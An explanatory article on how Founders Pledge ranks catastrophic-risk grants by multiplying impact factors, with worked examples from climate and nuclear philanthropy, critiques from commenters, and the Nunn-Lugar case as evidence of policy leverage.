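# Founders Pledge's impact multipliers for catastrophic-risk grantmaking

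## What are impact multipliers, and when can they be multiplied together?

An impact multiplier is a feature of the world that makes one funding opportunity (a charity, project or grant) more effective than another, other things equal. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, ranks grants by such features where it cannot measure results. It has moved more than $323 million to charities in ten years. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund supports work on nuclear war, pandemics and unsafe AI, which could kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilisation. The Fund granted $1.67 million to ten grantees in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). Christian Ruhl leads the organisation's work on these risks.

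### Ranking grants without measuring them

Researchers can test mosquito nets by giving them to some villages and not others, then comparing deaths, but nobody can run such a trial on nuclear war. In Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, a paper on grants for what happens after the first nuclear strike, Ruhl considers the alternatives and finds problems with each. Historical cases don't show what would have happened otherwise. Forecasters can pool their judgement, but on very rare events nobody can score them well enough to learn who is good. Wargames may not resemble a real nuclear war. Ruhl also recounts that when an official thought the Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven lacked military experience, Enthoven reportedly replied that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the official had.

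Estimating lives saved per dollar requires figures for the chance of the catastrophe, how much the grant lowers that chance, and the death toll. For nuclear war, all of these are guesses, and the error in each affects the final estimate.

Founders Pledge's climate team had faced a milder form of the same problem and stopped trying to pin down absolute cost-effectiveness. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021), in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, put the cost of averting a ton of carbon dioxide through advocacy between a tenth of a cent and $10, a range of 10,000 to 1. They argue that this uncertainty hardly matters to a donor, who mainly needs to know whether advocacy beats alternatives such as planting trees. Similarly, most people don't know their risk of dying in a car or on a motorcycle, but they can still be sure that the car is safer.

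A claim of relative cost-effectiveness might be that grant B achieves five times as much per dollar as grant A, without specifying how much either achieves. The comparison depends on A doing some good, because five times zero is still zero. A ranking therefore won't reassure a donor who doubts that any grant in the field helps.

### From climate to nuclear war

The climate team identified three sources of multipliers. The first is the habits of other donors, who neglect some work because it is unpopular, slow or risky. The second is the mechanics of the problem, such as when early subsidies set off a self-reinforcing fall in the price of solar panels. The third is advocacy, which can redirect public budgets far larger than any foundation's. The team had rough numbers for these multipliers but mostly withheld them to avoid implying false precision. It presented the multipliers as a guide to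 where to search and as a prior, or starting expectation, about how surprising it would be to find an excellent grant in a given place.

Kwa (2022) supplied the slogan and the most extreme example in *Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. In the example, Ana, an imaginary software engineer, spends a tenth of her $150,000 salary on socks for her colleagues. The socks would do 40 times as much good for a local homeless person, if the value of a dollar falls in proportion to the recipient's income, and 10 times as much again for the world's poorest people. Giving cash instead of socks doubles the effect, giving malaria nets instead of cash multiplies it by 8, and helping farmed animals instead of humans multiplies it by 10. Ana could also earn 4 times as much,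 give away 80% of her income instead of 10%, and gain another factor of 10 by trying to found a charity or a very lucrative company. Multiplied together, these factors come to 20,480,000. Kwa concludes that if Ana misses a single factor of 10, she loses 90% of the impact she could have had, however well she does on the rest.

Ruhl applied these terms to nuclear philanthropy and added the "critical multiplier", one of the few features that most sharply separate good opportunities from poor ones. His example comes from global health. Wealth is very unequal and an extra dollar helps a poorer person more, so deciding to help the world's poorest people rules out more alternatives than most other considerations could. The prevalence of mosquito-borne disease and the low cost of nets then narrow the choice to bednets. Ruhl wants to find "the nuclear equivalent of mosquito nets", and his candidate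 multipliers are the size of the war and the neglect of what follows the first strike.

### The formula

Give each grant a score on every feature: a₁, a₂ and so on for grant A, b₁, b₂ and so on for grant B. Then, per dollar,

impact of B ÷ impact of A = (b₁ ÷ a₁) × (b₂ ÷ a₂) × … × (bₙ ÷ aₙ)

Any feature the two grants share cancels out of the comparison. Advocacy might be worth 5 times as much as direct work, or 20 times, but if both grants fund advocacy, the ratio between them stays the same. A comparison can therefore be more certain than either of the estimates that go into it. The equation holds only if impact is a product of the listed features and the features do not overlap.

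Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) scored two invented organisations on seven features. Organisation A lobbies for carbon removal in Europe, and organisation B supports advanced geothermal energy in the United States. Both do advocacy and promote innovation, and they score similarly on region and organisational strength, so those four features barely affect the ratio of their overall scores. B scores higher on technology, on how useful its work would be if wind and solar power fell short of expectations, and slightly higher on the chance that no other donor would have paid. They simulated the product of all seven scores many times and report an average of 123 for B and 3.7 for A, a 33-fold gap that they round up to "about 40x". B scored higher than A in 91% of the simulations.

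### Errors that move together

The 2021 guide's rule for combining uncertain numbers is to multiply uncorrelated uncertainties and consider correlated ones jointly. Two uncertainties are uncorrelated when learning how one turns out gives no information about the other.

If three multipliers are each uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning the high end of each plausible range is three times the low end, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 when the errors are independent and 27 when they move together. Independent errors partly cancel because a high guess on one multiplier will often offset a low guess on another. If those errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product's uncertainty factor is e raised to the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual factors, which is e^(√3 × ln 3), or about 6.7. Errors that move together don't offset each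 other, so the uncertainty is the full 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

Ackva's team got this wrong in 2023. They described a climate grant as a chain of four uncertain steps: whether the money is additional (a factor of 3), whether the advocacy changes policy (10), whether the policy works (10) and whether it spreads abroad (10). They multiplied these to get an uncertainty of 3,000, because they treated the steps as independent. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the piece, pointed out that 3,000 is correct for perfectly correlated errors, and that independent errors give about 63. Ackva accepted the correction, but replied that a range of that order is still too wide to show whether a grant clears a fixed bar, and that realistic cases have seven or more uncertain steps. His reply is reasonable, since seven independent steps with a factor of 10 each would leave an uncertainty of about 440. The correction also strengthens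 the case for the method, because a 33-fold gap between two grants is more informative when the uncertainty is 63 than when it is 3,000.

Correlation can also change which grant is best. In a toy case from the guide, warming is equally likely to reach 3 or 6 degrees, and mainstream clean technologies are equally likely to succeed or fail. The probability that they fail and warming reaches 6 degrees is 0.4, as is the probability that they succeed and warming reaches 3 degrees. If the two outcomes were independent, each of these probabilities would be 0.25. In another illustration, Ackva and colleagues suppose that a ton of carbon does 12 times as much damage in the hotter world.

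A grant that averts one ton only if mainstream technologies fail can be worth about three times as much as a grant that averts one ton only if they succeed, even when multiplying the averages makes them equal. Each grant has a 50% chance of working and the average ton does 6.5 units of damage, so each scores 3.25. But in this example, a ton is likely to do more damage if mainstream technologies fail. Accounting for this, the first grant is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 4.9 and the second 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.6. Ruhl relies on the same reasoning when he favours nuclear grants that still work after deterrence has failed.

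### One fact under two names

Double counting is a separate error that simulation can't fix. Suppose grant B's only advantage over grant A is that other donors avoid it, which makes each dollar 5 times as useful. An analyst who enters 5 for "neglected" and another 5 for "too controversial for most donors" will report 25. But the controversy causes the neglect, so both factors count the same advantage. The analyst can avoid this by scoring each new feature only among grants that already match on the earlier ones. In this example, controversial grants are no better than other equally neglected grants, so the second factor is 1.

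Ackva's team concedes in the guide that its multipliers are not all independent and should not simply be multiplied together. For example, the guide treats patience and risk tolerance as corollaries of neglectedness, and one of its five reasons for favouring advocacy is that donors probably underfund it. In 2023, Ackva and colleagues listed what they call a minimum set of features, with separate entries for a field's funding, how much others have already tried, and how many groups are doing similar work. A crowded field would score badly on all three for largely the same reason.

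### Which ratio to trust

Grilo also advised dividing one expected value by the other and never averaging the ratios. Suppose grants A and B are each worth either 1 or 10, with equal chance and independently of each other. Each is worth 5.5 on average, so a donor should be indifferent between them. But the ratio of A to B is equally likely to be 1, 1, 10 or 0.1, which averages about 3. The ratio of B to A also averages about 3, so each grant looks about three times as good as the other. This happens because a ratio of 10 raises the average far more than a ratio of 0.1 lowers it.

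Ackva agreed in general. He explained that the team had plotted the ratios to show that B does better than A in 91% of simulated worlds, even though the value of each is very uncertain. The objection does not affect the 33-fold gap, which compares two averages. Grilo answered that donors should not maximise how often a grant wins either. A one-in-ten chance of achieving 100 is worth 10 on average, twice as much as a certain 5, but it does worse than the certain 5 in nine worlds out of ten. Grants against rare catastrophes often have odds like these. The 91% should not decide the ranking, but it is a useful sign of how easily further research might overturn it.

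### Long chains of guesses

In the comments, one reader raised a more basic objection to Kwa's figure of 20 million. Citing essays by Brian Tomasik, who writes on charity effectiveness, the reader doubted that real differences come anywhere near that size, because every action also has indirect effects, which add to the direct ones instead of multiplying with them. Another comment puts the indirect effects of Ana's socks at about a thousandth or more of the effects of founding a charity. If that is right and the indirect effects are good, the true ratio is at most about 1,000, whatever the product of the multipliers.

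Choosing the option with the highest estimate inflates the numbers further. On average, that option will be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate taken alone is unbiased. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten grants are all worth 10, and each estimate is either 5 or 15 with equal chance. The highest estimate will almost always be 15. The effect is greater when many multipliers are multiplied together, because the errors are wider.

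The climate team has partial answers. Its 2021 guide recommends extremely conservative assumptions, which protect a donor from overrating a grant in absolute terms. But applying the same discount to every grant doesn't change their ranking, and the grants with the least reliable numbers need the largest discount. The team comes closer to an answer in a 2023 update on the method. It presumes there that a claim of "highest impact", in many fields of climate philanthropy, is most likely a false positive, and it gives very little weight to a charity's own story, even a plausible one. Its simulation also allows for correlated errors and identifies the uncertainties whose resolution would do most to change a decision.

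Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the form of such arguments in 2014. They use what he called sequence thinking, which breaks a decision into steps, makes a best guess at each and accepts the result. If one of the multiplied guesses is wrong by a factor of 10, so is the answer. Cluster thinking limits the effect of such an error by looking at the decision from several angles and restricting the weight of any one of them, especially a fragile one.

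Multiplying seven features is sequence thinking, but Ackva's team defends the result in terms close to cluster thinking, as many weak pieces of evidence that together support a strong comparison. That defence works when the evidence points the same way, as in the geothermal example, where B leads or roughly ties on every feature. It fails when one very large factor outweighs several smaller ones that favour the other option. Ruhl's nuclear argument starts with a very large factor, an illustrative 10,000 for the size of the war, so Karnofsky's warning applies more strongly to it than to the geothermal example.

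The principles have changed little since 2021, the year to which Founders Pledge's *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026) traces the climate team's current framework. The same document offers the team's tool to organisations working on other causes. The multipliers that the team left mostly unquantified in 2021 now feed a model which, according to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026), helped it estimate how much of its money to shift towards Europe after the war between the United States and Iran. Correlation already shaped the team's whole portfolio in 2021, when it paired support for new clean technologies with efforts to keep countries from locking themselves into long-lived fossil-fuel plants, because those efforts matter most where new technologies can do least. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to political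 risk in different regions, noting that an even split between American and European climate policy spreads little risk if the same political backlash threatens both. Ruhl adopted the earlier, looser version, in which multipliers are mainly reasons to search in one place before another and only some are quantified.

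## Why favour the largest wars and the most neglected work?

Ruhl's best-known conclusion is that nuclear donors should put more money into work "right of boom", which deals with what happens after the first nuclear weapon goes off, such as keeping a limited war from escalating, ending it, protecting civilians and feeding the survivors. Most of the field works "left of boom", trying to prevent that first use through deterrence, disarmament and arms control. He bases this conclusion on his two candidate multipliers, severity and neglect.

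### How much worse is a large war?

In the right-of-boom paper for Founders Pledge, Ruhl gets his illustrative factor of 10,000 by comparing a nuclear terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people with an all-out war that kills 1 billion.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl's longer guide from 2023, also compares published estimates of deaths from 1 bomb and from 100. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people, so 100 such bombs would kill 7 to 14 million if deaths rose in proportion. But Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of that size would kill 27 million people directly and could starve more than 250 million. The famine would come from "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the climate. Ruhl concludes that, in orders of magnitude, going from 1 bomb to 100 multiplies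 deaths by about 1,000.

The estimates imply a factor of 2,000 to 4,000, so Ruhl's figure leaves some room for error. Without the famine, the factor falls to between 190 and 390. A hundred bombs would still be more than a hundred times as bad as one, but most of the extra severity depends on nuclear winter, which scientists dispute. Estimates of the cooling from this war range from very little, mostly near the poles, to almost 2°C. Many of the highest death toll estimates are based on the assumption that people would not adapt their farming. How much soot reaches the upper atmosphere also depends on the weather and the targets, since strikes on missile silos in a desert produce less smoke than strikes on cities. Alan Robock and Brian Toon, who led much of the research behind the high estimates, agreed with Ruhl that targeting is crucial.

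Grilo pointed out that in Xia's data the number of people without food rises roughly in proportion to the amount of soot. A straight line through zero accounts for 96.8% of the variation. This gives little reason to think that, among wars large enough to cool the planet, the bigger ones are disproportionately worse. There could still be a jump between one bomb and a hundred, because a single bomb might not affect the climate at all. Ruhl accepts that the curve may flatten at some point but argues that donors need only a coarse distinction between small wars and big ones.

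The largest wars might also cause civilisation to collapse. Ruhl knows of no nuclear-winter modeller who claims the cooling would directly cause human extinction. He relies instead on Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, who argues that we can't assume an industrial society would recover from collapse, or recover with decent values. The risk of a failed or bad recovery could raise the severity factor well above what immediate deaths alone would imply, but nobody can say by how much.

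One objection is that even a small nuclear war would break the taboo on nuclear weapons and lead to many more such wars. Ruhl replies that Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s did not lead other states to adopt them widely. One case involving a different weapon is weak evidence, but it is enough to support his modest claim that a small nuclear war could either weaken or strengthen the taboo.

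### Weighing severity by probability

The factor of 10,000 applies only if the attack and the war are equally likely. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, whom Ruhl cites, averaged several estimates to get a yearly chance of 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. If one in ten US-Russian nuclear wars became all-out and killed 1 billion people, the expected toll would be 380,000 deaths a year. Terrorists would have to kill 100,000 people almost four times a year to match that. On these guesses, the difference in severity easily outweighs the difference in probability.

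Grilo used the record of past wars to reach a different conclusion. Their death tolls roughly follow a power law, meaning that the chance that a war kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−α). He cited estimates of α that average 1.6. He then multiplied deaths by their probability density and argued that work on wars 1,000 times as deadly should receive 0.00158% as much money.

That figure is too low for comparing classes of war, because it compares wars at two exact death tolls and deadlier wars spread over a much wider range of tolls. If one class covers wars that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people and another covers wars that kill 10 million to 100 million, expected deaths in each class are proportional to x^(1−α), and the deadlier class accounts for 1.6% as many expected deaths as the other. This still supports Grilo's general point, because smaller wars account for most of the expected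 deaths when α is above 1, even though Ruhl cites the power law as a reason to worry most about total war. The better reply to Grilo is that almost all past wars were conventional, so their record is a poor guide to a war with thousands of nuclear warheads.

Severity also does not favour work after the first strike over work before it. Let p be the yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, q the chance that the war then becomes all-out, and D the damage if it does. The expected damage from all-out war is p × q × D. Cutting either p or q by a tenth reduces this expected damage by a tenth, but cutting p also prevents smaller nuclear wars. Severity is a reason to work on great-power war instead of terrorism. The choice between prevention and limitation depends on whether a donor can reduce p or q more cheaply. Nobody knows which, so Ruhl turns to neglectedness.

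### One dollar in thirty

Ruhl searched the "Nuclear Issues" grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation grants, for those that were, or might be, right of boom, judging by their descriptions. He also checked other funders' records and added ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He concluded that right-of-boom work received at most one thirtieth of the field's money. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told him that even this estimate seemed too high.

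The 19 entries in the appendix of the Founders Pledge paper total $16.7 million. The foundation Good Ventures and its adviser Open Philanthropy provided two thirds of that, $11.2 million, so a different decision by this one group of donors would have changed the total substantially. A $500,000 grant to the University of California at Berkeley appears twice. Ruhl marked ten entries, worth $3.3 million, as "unclear", and without them the share falls to about one in forty.

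The list also shows which right-of-boom work donors neglected most. Research on nuclear winter and emergency food received $12.5 million. The other clear entries total $1 million, with $400,000 for research on controlling escalation between major powers and $600,000 for a code of conduct on nuclear command systems. Work on keeping a war small, which is central to Ruhl's argument, received about one dollar in 500. A donor guided by neglect should prefer this work to more research on nuclear winter.

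The field's total funding is uncertain. Longview Philanthropy, another catastrophic-risk grantmaker, cites an index total of $51.9 million for 2018 and a separate estimate of $81 million for the field. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives the 2018 index total as $83.7 million. If the field is larger than Ruhl thought and the missing grants are mostly left of boom, the right-of-boom share is even smaller.

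A 30-fold funding gap would make a dollar to the less-funded work 30 times as useful if each doubling of funding achieved the same additional good, because a dollar's value would then be inversely proportional to the money already spent. If its value is instead inversely proportional to the square root of that spending, the multiplier is about 5.5. Both figures also assume that the two kinds of work are equally promising. Ruhl calls 30 a possible multiplier and thinks the true figure is probably higher.

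### Is the neglect undue?

Donors may have good reasons to avoid a field, so Ruhl looks for "undue" neglect, where the reasons are unrelated to how much good a grant would do. He considers eight explanations.

Several of the reasons for this neglect concern values and reputation, which don't affect how many lives a grant might save. Some funders see disarmament as an end in itself, so they care less about the difference between a small nuclear war and a large one. Acton said that people on the left avoid the subject because the idea that nuclear war can be controlled could become an argument for new low-yield weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. Foundation boards may also dislike being associated with Cold War hawks.

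Funders may also neglect this work because they think that nobody can limit a nuclear war once it starts, or that trying to do so is dangerous. Either belief would justify the neglect if it were true. Ruhl replies to the first that nobody knows whether a nuclear war can be limited, because nuclear powers have never fought one against each other. That is a good reason to pay for some research, but it isn't evidence that the research will find a way to limit a war.

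Experts may also have no interest in the work, or may not propose it because they expect funders to refuse. Ruhl counts this as another reason for neglect that is unrelated to merit, but it affects what a donor can fund, since money achieves little without good people to spend it on. Donors may have to create the projects themselves. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, its staff worked with the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis to develop a proposal on how to end a nuclear war, then gave the project $400,000.

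Governments may fill part of the gap. US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, does some right-of-boom work, but Ruhl could not measure it because it is secret. He suspects there is little. In support, he retells a story about Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist, who told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute led the world in thinking about how to end a nuclear war because two junior employees had spent a couple of days on it.

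Grilo objected that philanthropy is too small a share of spending on reducing nuclear risk for changes in it to matter much. He put the total at about $4 billion a year, of which $47 million from foundations is 1.2%. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives a figure of the same order, about $2.3 billion a year, for US federal spending on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction. The objection is strong against the idea that a fall in philanthropy makes every nuclear grant much more valuable, but weaker against the case for funding escalation control, because most of those billions pay for other things.

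### Seatbelts and hotlines

Ruhl combines severity and neglect in a strategy called "robust diversification", which he took from the climate team. It means funding approaches that fail in different circumstances and prioritising those that still work when things go badly. Funding only prevention would leave the field with nothing to offer if deterrence fails. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ruhl compared the strategy to road safety. Traffic lights and driving tests prevent crashes, but cars also have seatbelts because crashes still happen.

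Hotlines are his most concrete example. If a weapon goes off by accident, its owner needs to reach the other side before that side retaliates. The United States and Russia have had a direct link since the Cuban Missile Crisis, originally by teletype and now by something like email over satellites. China has a record of not answering. In 2001, an encounter with Chinese fighter jets forced an American spy plane to land on Hainan Island, and Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to contact them.

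Ruhl suggests that a donor could fund a study of Chinese attitudes to hotlines, along with unofficial talks about using them. Such a grant would be cheap and could help in a large war, and the case for it avoids the dispute over nuclear winter. It would also help before any weapon goes off, so its value does not depend entirely on the right-of-boom argument. Its weakness is that the talks might not persuade Chinese leaders to answer the hotline.

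### Would the money arrive anyway?

Grilo's main objection to the one-in-thirty figure is that it counts only past spending. If a full-scale nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of starting in a given year, and the world would then spend $1 trillion on its consequences, expected right-of-boom spending is $1 billion a year. Even if a dollar does 30 times as much good spent in advance as after the war starts, that $1 billion is equivalent to about $33 million a year spent in advance. Philanthropists were spending about $30 million a year on prevention, so the gap between prevention and right-of-boom spending disappears.

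In the comments on the Founders Pledge guide, Ruhl answered that many nuclear wars would escalate faster than funders and governments can act. New food technologies take years to develop, and governments change nuclear policy slowly. A war might also wipe out foundations' investments, leaving them nothing to give. Ackva added that the discount should probably be in the thousands, and perhaps infinite in some cases, because nobody can set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow after the missiles have been launched.

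The result depends on the discount. At a discount of 1,000, Grilo's $1 billion is worth only $1 million a year, and most of the gap remains. But the right discount varies with the type of work. Escalation control could be worthless if it starts after the war does, so Ackva's figure looks reasonable there. Food relief would continue for months or years, and governments would surely pay for much of it. Grilo's objection therefore applies most to this kind of work, which received most of the money in Ruhl's list, though research into emergency foods still has to begin early.

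### When the work might do harm

Leaders may be more willing to risk a nuclear war if they believe they can keep it small or that their citizens would survive it. Lewis, who reviewed Ruhl's draft, recalled that Kahn's enthusiasm for escalation control and civil defence was part of a way of thinking that seemed to drive the arms race. He added that people could still do such work with integrity.

A small increase in the chance of first use could outweigh the benefits of making escalation less likely. Suppose a research programme cuts the chance of escalation from 50% to 40%. Expected damage from all-out war still rises if the programme also increases the chance of first use by more than a quarter, for example from 1.1% to 1.4% a year, which is too small a change for anyone to detect.

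Ruhl replies that accidents can start a war whatever leaders believe, and that civil defence may discourage an attack by making its results less certain. Grilo doubted the second point, because the economist Chris Blattman lists uncertainty as one of five causes of war. Ruhl accepts the danger as a fair concern and wants more research on it.

He also argues that left-of-boom work carries similar risks. States that gave up nuclear weapons might turn to biological ones, which could be worse. James Scouras, a nuclear risk specialist who reviewed the guide, has written that we often don't know whether measures such as reducing arsenals would help or harm on balance. So we can't presume that prevention is safe, but that doesn't make right-of-boom work any safer.

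Multipliers change the size of a grant's effect but not its direction, so grantmakers cannot use them to tell whether a grant will help or harm. If a grant does harm, a multiplier of 30 makes it 30 times as harmful. Neglect may even be a warning sign, since some funders may have avoided the work because they thought it was dangerous.

### The field since 2023

In 2023 a reader asked Ruhl what the world would look like in a few years if his paper's success were at the 95th percentile. He described a deliberately optimistic scenario, not a forecast, in which three years later total nuclear funding had grown tenfold and right-of-boom work received perhaps a quarter of it.

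The total has not come close to that. Nuclear philanthropy averaged about $47 million a year before its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, withdrew, and Ruhl expected about $32 million a year afterwards. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that, counting new funders, the shortfall would be only about $5 million a year. Later that year, however, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its foundation had begun to fund nuclear work. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, MacArthur left because its board no longer saw a path to its goal of eliminating weapons-usable nuclear material by 2025. Ruhl has a different goal, minimising the damage from war, so MacArthur's exit is only weak evidence against the grants he favours.

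The grantmakers Founders Pledge, Longview, PAX sapiens and the Carnegie Corporation of New York launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in April 2025 with $10.2 million in new funding, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 projects that received a total of $5.44 million through the consortium's first open call.

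Judging by their titles, two of the projects are clearly right of boom: $650,000 for a study of whether deterrence can be restored after it fails, and $491,000 for modelling the effects of nuclear war. Together they make up 21% of the round. Three more, on escalation management, crisis channels and escalation in space, might also count, which would raise the share to 47%. The $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war made up 24% of what Founders Pledge's own fund granted in 2025.

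These shares are close to Ruhl's quarter, but they cover only two small programmes. The three clear grants total about $1.5 million, which is also roughly the yearly average in Ruhl's list for 2012 to 2022. That would be 5% of the field's funding of about $30 million a year. The true share may be higher, because Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) also mentions simulations to test ways of de-escalating.

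The change is clearer in who funds the work and what they fund. Founders Pledge is not among the listed funders of the Consortium's two clearly right-of-boom projects, and two of the three recent grants concern deterrence after it has failed and how to end a war, which donors had barely funded before. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) lists escalation and crisis instability as one of three priorities for Consortium funding, with decisions due in late autumn or winter 2026.

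If more funders follow, the neglectedness multiplier will shrink. Money is already short both for preventing the use of nuclear weapons and for limiting the damage after they are used. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals in the first round at more than $68 million, over 12 times what the Consortium awarded.

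## How much can a grant gain by influencing governments?

A plan for ending a nuclear war can save lives only if a government adopts it. Governments also spend far more on nuclear weapons than foundations spend on nuclear risk, which is about $30 million a year. Ruhl's guide to nuclear philanthropy therefore includes leverage among its multipliers. Leverage is the amount of other people's money or power, usually a government's, that a grant redirects per dollar. If $1 of advocacy changes how a government spends $50, and public money does as much good as the donor's own, the advocacy achieves 50 times as much as spending the dollar directly.

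Ruhl's other reason for influencing governments is that they make all the decisions about nuclear weapons, often in secret. A foundation can't dismantle warheads itself. Nearly all nuclear grants therefore aim to influence governments, so leverage does little to distinguish between them. It does distinguish policy work from the few things donors can do alone, such as research on emergency food. Among policy grants, the ranking depends on how much each could change and how likely it is to succeed.

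### Great powers as a yes-or-no feature

Ruhl also favours grants that shape the behaviour of the great powers, chiefly the United States, Russia and China. These states could start the most destructive wars, and weaker states tend to follow their lead. A change in American policy, for example, is likely to affect the rest of NATO.

Because people disagree about which states are great powers, Founders Pledge suggests a "simplistic binary multiplier" that a grant either gets or doesn't. Ruhl's right-of-boom paper had proposed using the size of a state's arsenal or its military spending to produce rough numbers. The binary version is safer because a grant already gets credit for addressing the largest wars through the severity multiplier. Scoring it on arsenal size as well would count much of that advantage twice, since only a great power's influence on its allies isn't already covered.

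A yes-or-no feature can narrow a search, but it doesn't provide a number to multiply. It also ignores how hard each government is to influence, and it can exclude too much. For example, a war between India and Pakistan might starve more than 250 million people without involving the United States, Russia or China. The Fund does not apply the rule strictly. In 2025 it gave $250,000 for a dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts, but it also gave $40,000 to Inter Mediate, a group of former diplomats, for work with nuclear experts from countries that could include India, Pakistan and North Korea.

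### Fifty public dollars for one

Ruhl's main example of leverage is the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation had funded research on the danger. Ashton Carter, a Harvard professor who later became Secretary of Defense, led a study of how Soviet control over nuclear weapons might break down. He briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on it and helped their staff draft the law.

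The guide estimates that the foundations spent $5 million to $10 million over several years. The US government spent more than $5 billion on the programme between 1992 and 2005. Ruhl takes the higher cost and gives the foundations 10% of the credit:

0.10 × $5 billion ÷ $10 million = 50

Each philanthropic dollar therefore moved 50 public dollars. The programme eliminated more than 7,500 warheads, so applying the same 10% gives about 75 warheads eliminated per million philanthropic dollars.

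With 1% of the credit, the result falls to 5 public dollars and 7.5 warheads. With 10% of the credit and a cost of $5 million, it rises to 100 public dollars and 150 warheads. Varying the cost within Ruhl's range can at most double the result, but the share of credit is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 10.

The cost estimate may also be too low. The historian Benjamin Soskis studied the case in 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and his notes are the guide's main source. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) states that MacArthur gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in 1989. This was the last of seven grants MacArthur had made to Brookings since 1984. Carnegie had been funding research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983. If all the preparatory work cost $50 million, 10% of the credit gives a multiplier of 10.

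### Would the law have passed anyway?

Ruhl's 10% could be the foundations' share of the credit for the programme or the chance that it would not have existed without them. A donor needs the second number. If a law has a 60% chance of passing with a grant and a 50% chance without it, the grant's expected impact is 10% of the law's effects. Shares of credit are a poor substitute because several people can each be indispensable to the same law, and if each claims all of its effects, the claims add up to several times the law's actual effects.

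The best evidence that the foundations made a difference is that a similar bill failed just before Carter's briefings. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdrew that bill, which many in Congress saw as humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union, in November 1991. Six days later, Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar, and then a larger group of senators. The Senate passed the new version by 86 votes to 8 within ten days of the first briefing. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly.

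The failed bill is weak evidence of what would have happened without the study, although Soskis notes that some accounts treat it as a scientific "control". In the same weeks, Nunn also gained a Republican partner, and Soviet officials came to Washington to ask for help storing and dismantling their weapons. The senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast.

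If he is right, the foundations mainly helped the law pass sooner. Few additional warheads may have been eliminated as a result, since a later law could have eliminated most of the same ones. But a delay of even a few months could have left weapons unguarded while the country that owned them was collapsing. Counting dollars moved or warheads eliminated misses the benefit of avoiding that delay.

Others give philanthropy more credit. Notes that Open Philanthropy (2014) published from a conversation with the nuclear grantmaker Carl Robichaud describe the programme as starting outside government, largely from research and pilot projects funded by MacArthur, Carnegie and the Ford Foundation. That account would justify a larger share of the credit, but it also adds a third foundation's money to the cost.

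### Learning from a success

Ruhl chose Nunn-Lugar, a case already widely considered a triumph. Open Philanthropy named a room in its San Francisco office after the program, and *Seven Philanthropic Wins* (Budiman, 2024) describes Nunn-Lugar as one of seven successes. Soskis drew on a case study from a casebook of foundation achievements, and GiveWell criticized that book for not comparing successes with failures.

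Suppose foundations paid for ten programmes like this one, at the same cost, and the other nine changed nothing. Even if this one yielded 50 public dollars per philanthropic dollar, the average across all ten would be 5. A donor who could not have identified the successful programme in advance should therefore expect 5.

Defenders of policy grants can reply that they expect most such grants to fail. If a success moves 50 dollars for every dollar spent, and public dollars do as much good as private ones, donors break even when one grant in 50 succeeds. This is a good reason to tolerate failures, but it isn't evidence of how often grants succeed.

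In the guide's executive summary, Ruhl proposes a large project on deterrence between the United States, Russia and China, possibly copying the funding strategy behind Nunn-Lugar. Early research could again be ready when politicians need it. But in 1991 Soviet officials were asking for American help. By 2023 Russia had suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and China was reluctant to negotiate any limits.

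### Money moved and harm averted

Ruhl wants to minimise war damage rather than to disarm, so the number of warheads does not measure progress towards his goal. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, and additional warheads aimed at the same target add little damage. Eliminating a quarter of such an arsenal could reduce the damage from an all-out war by much less than a quarter.

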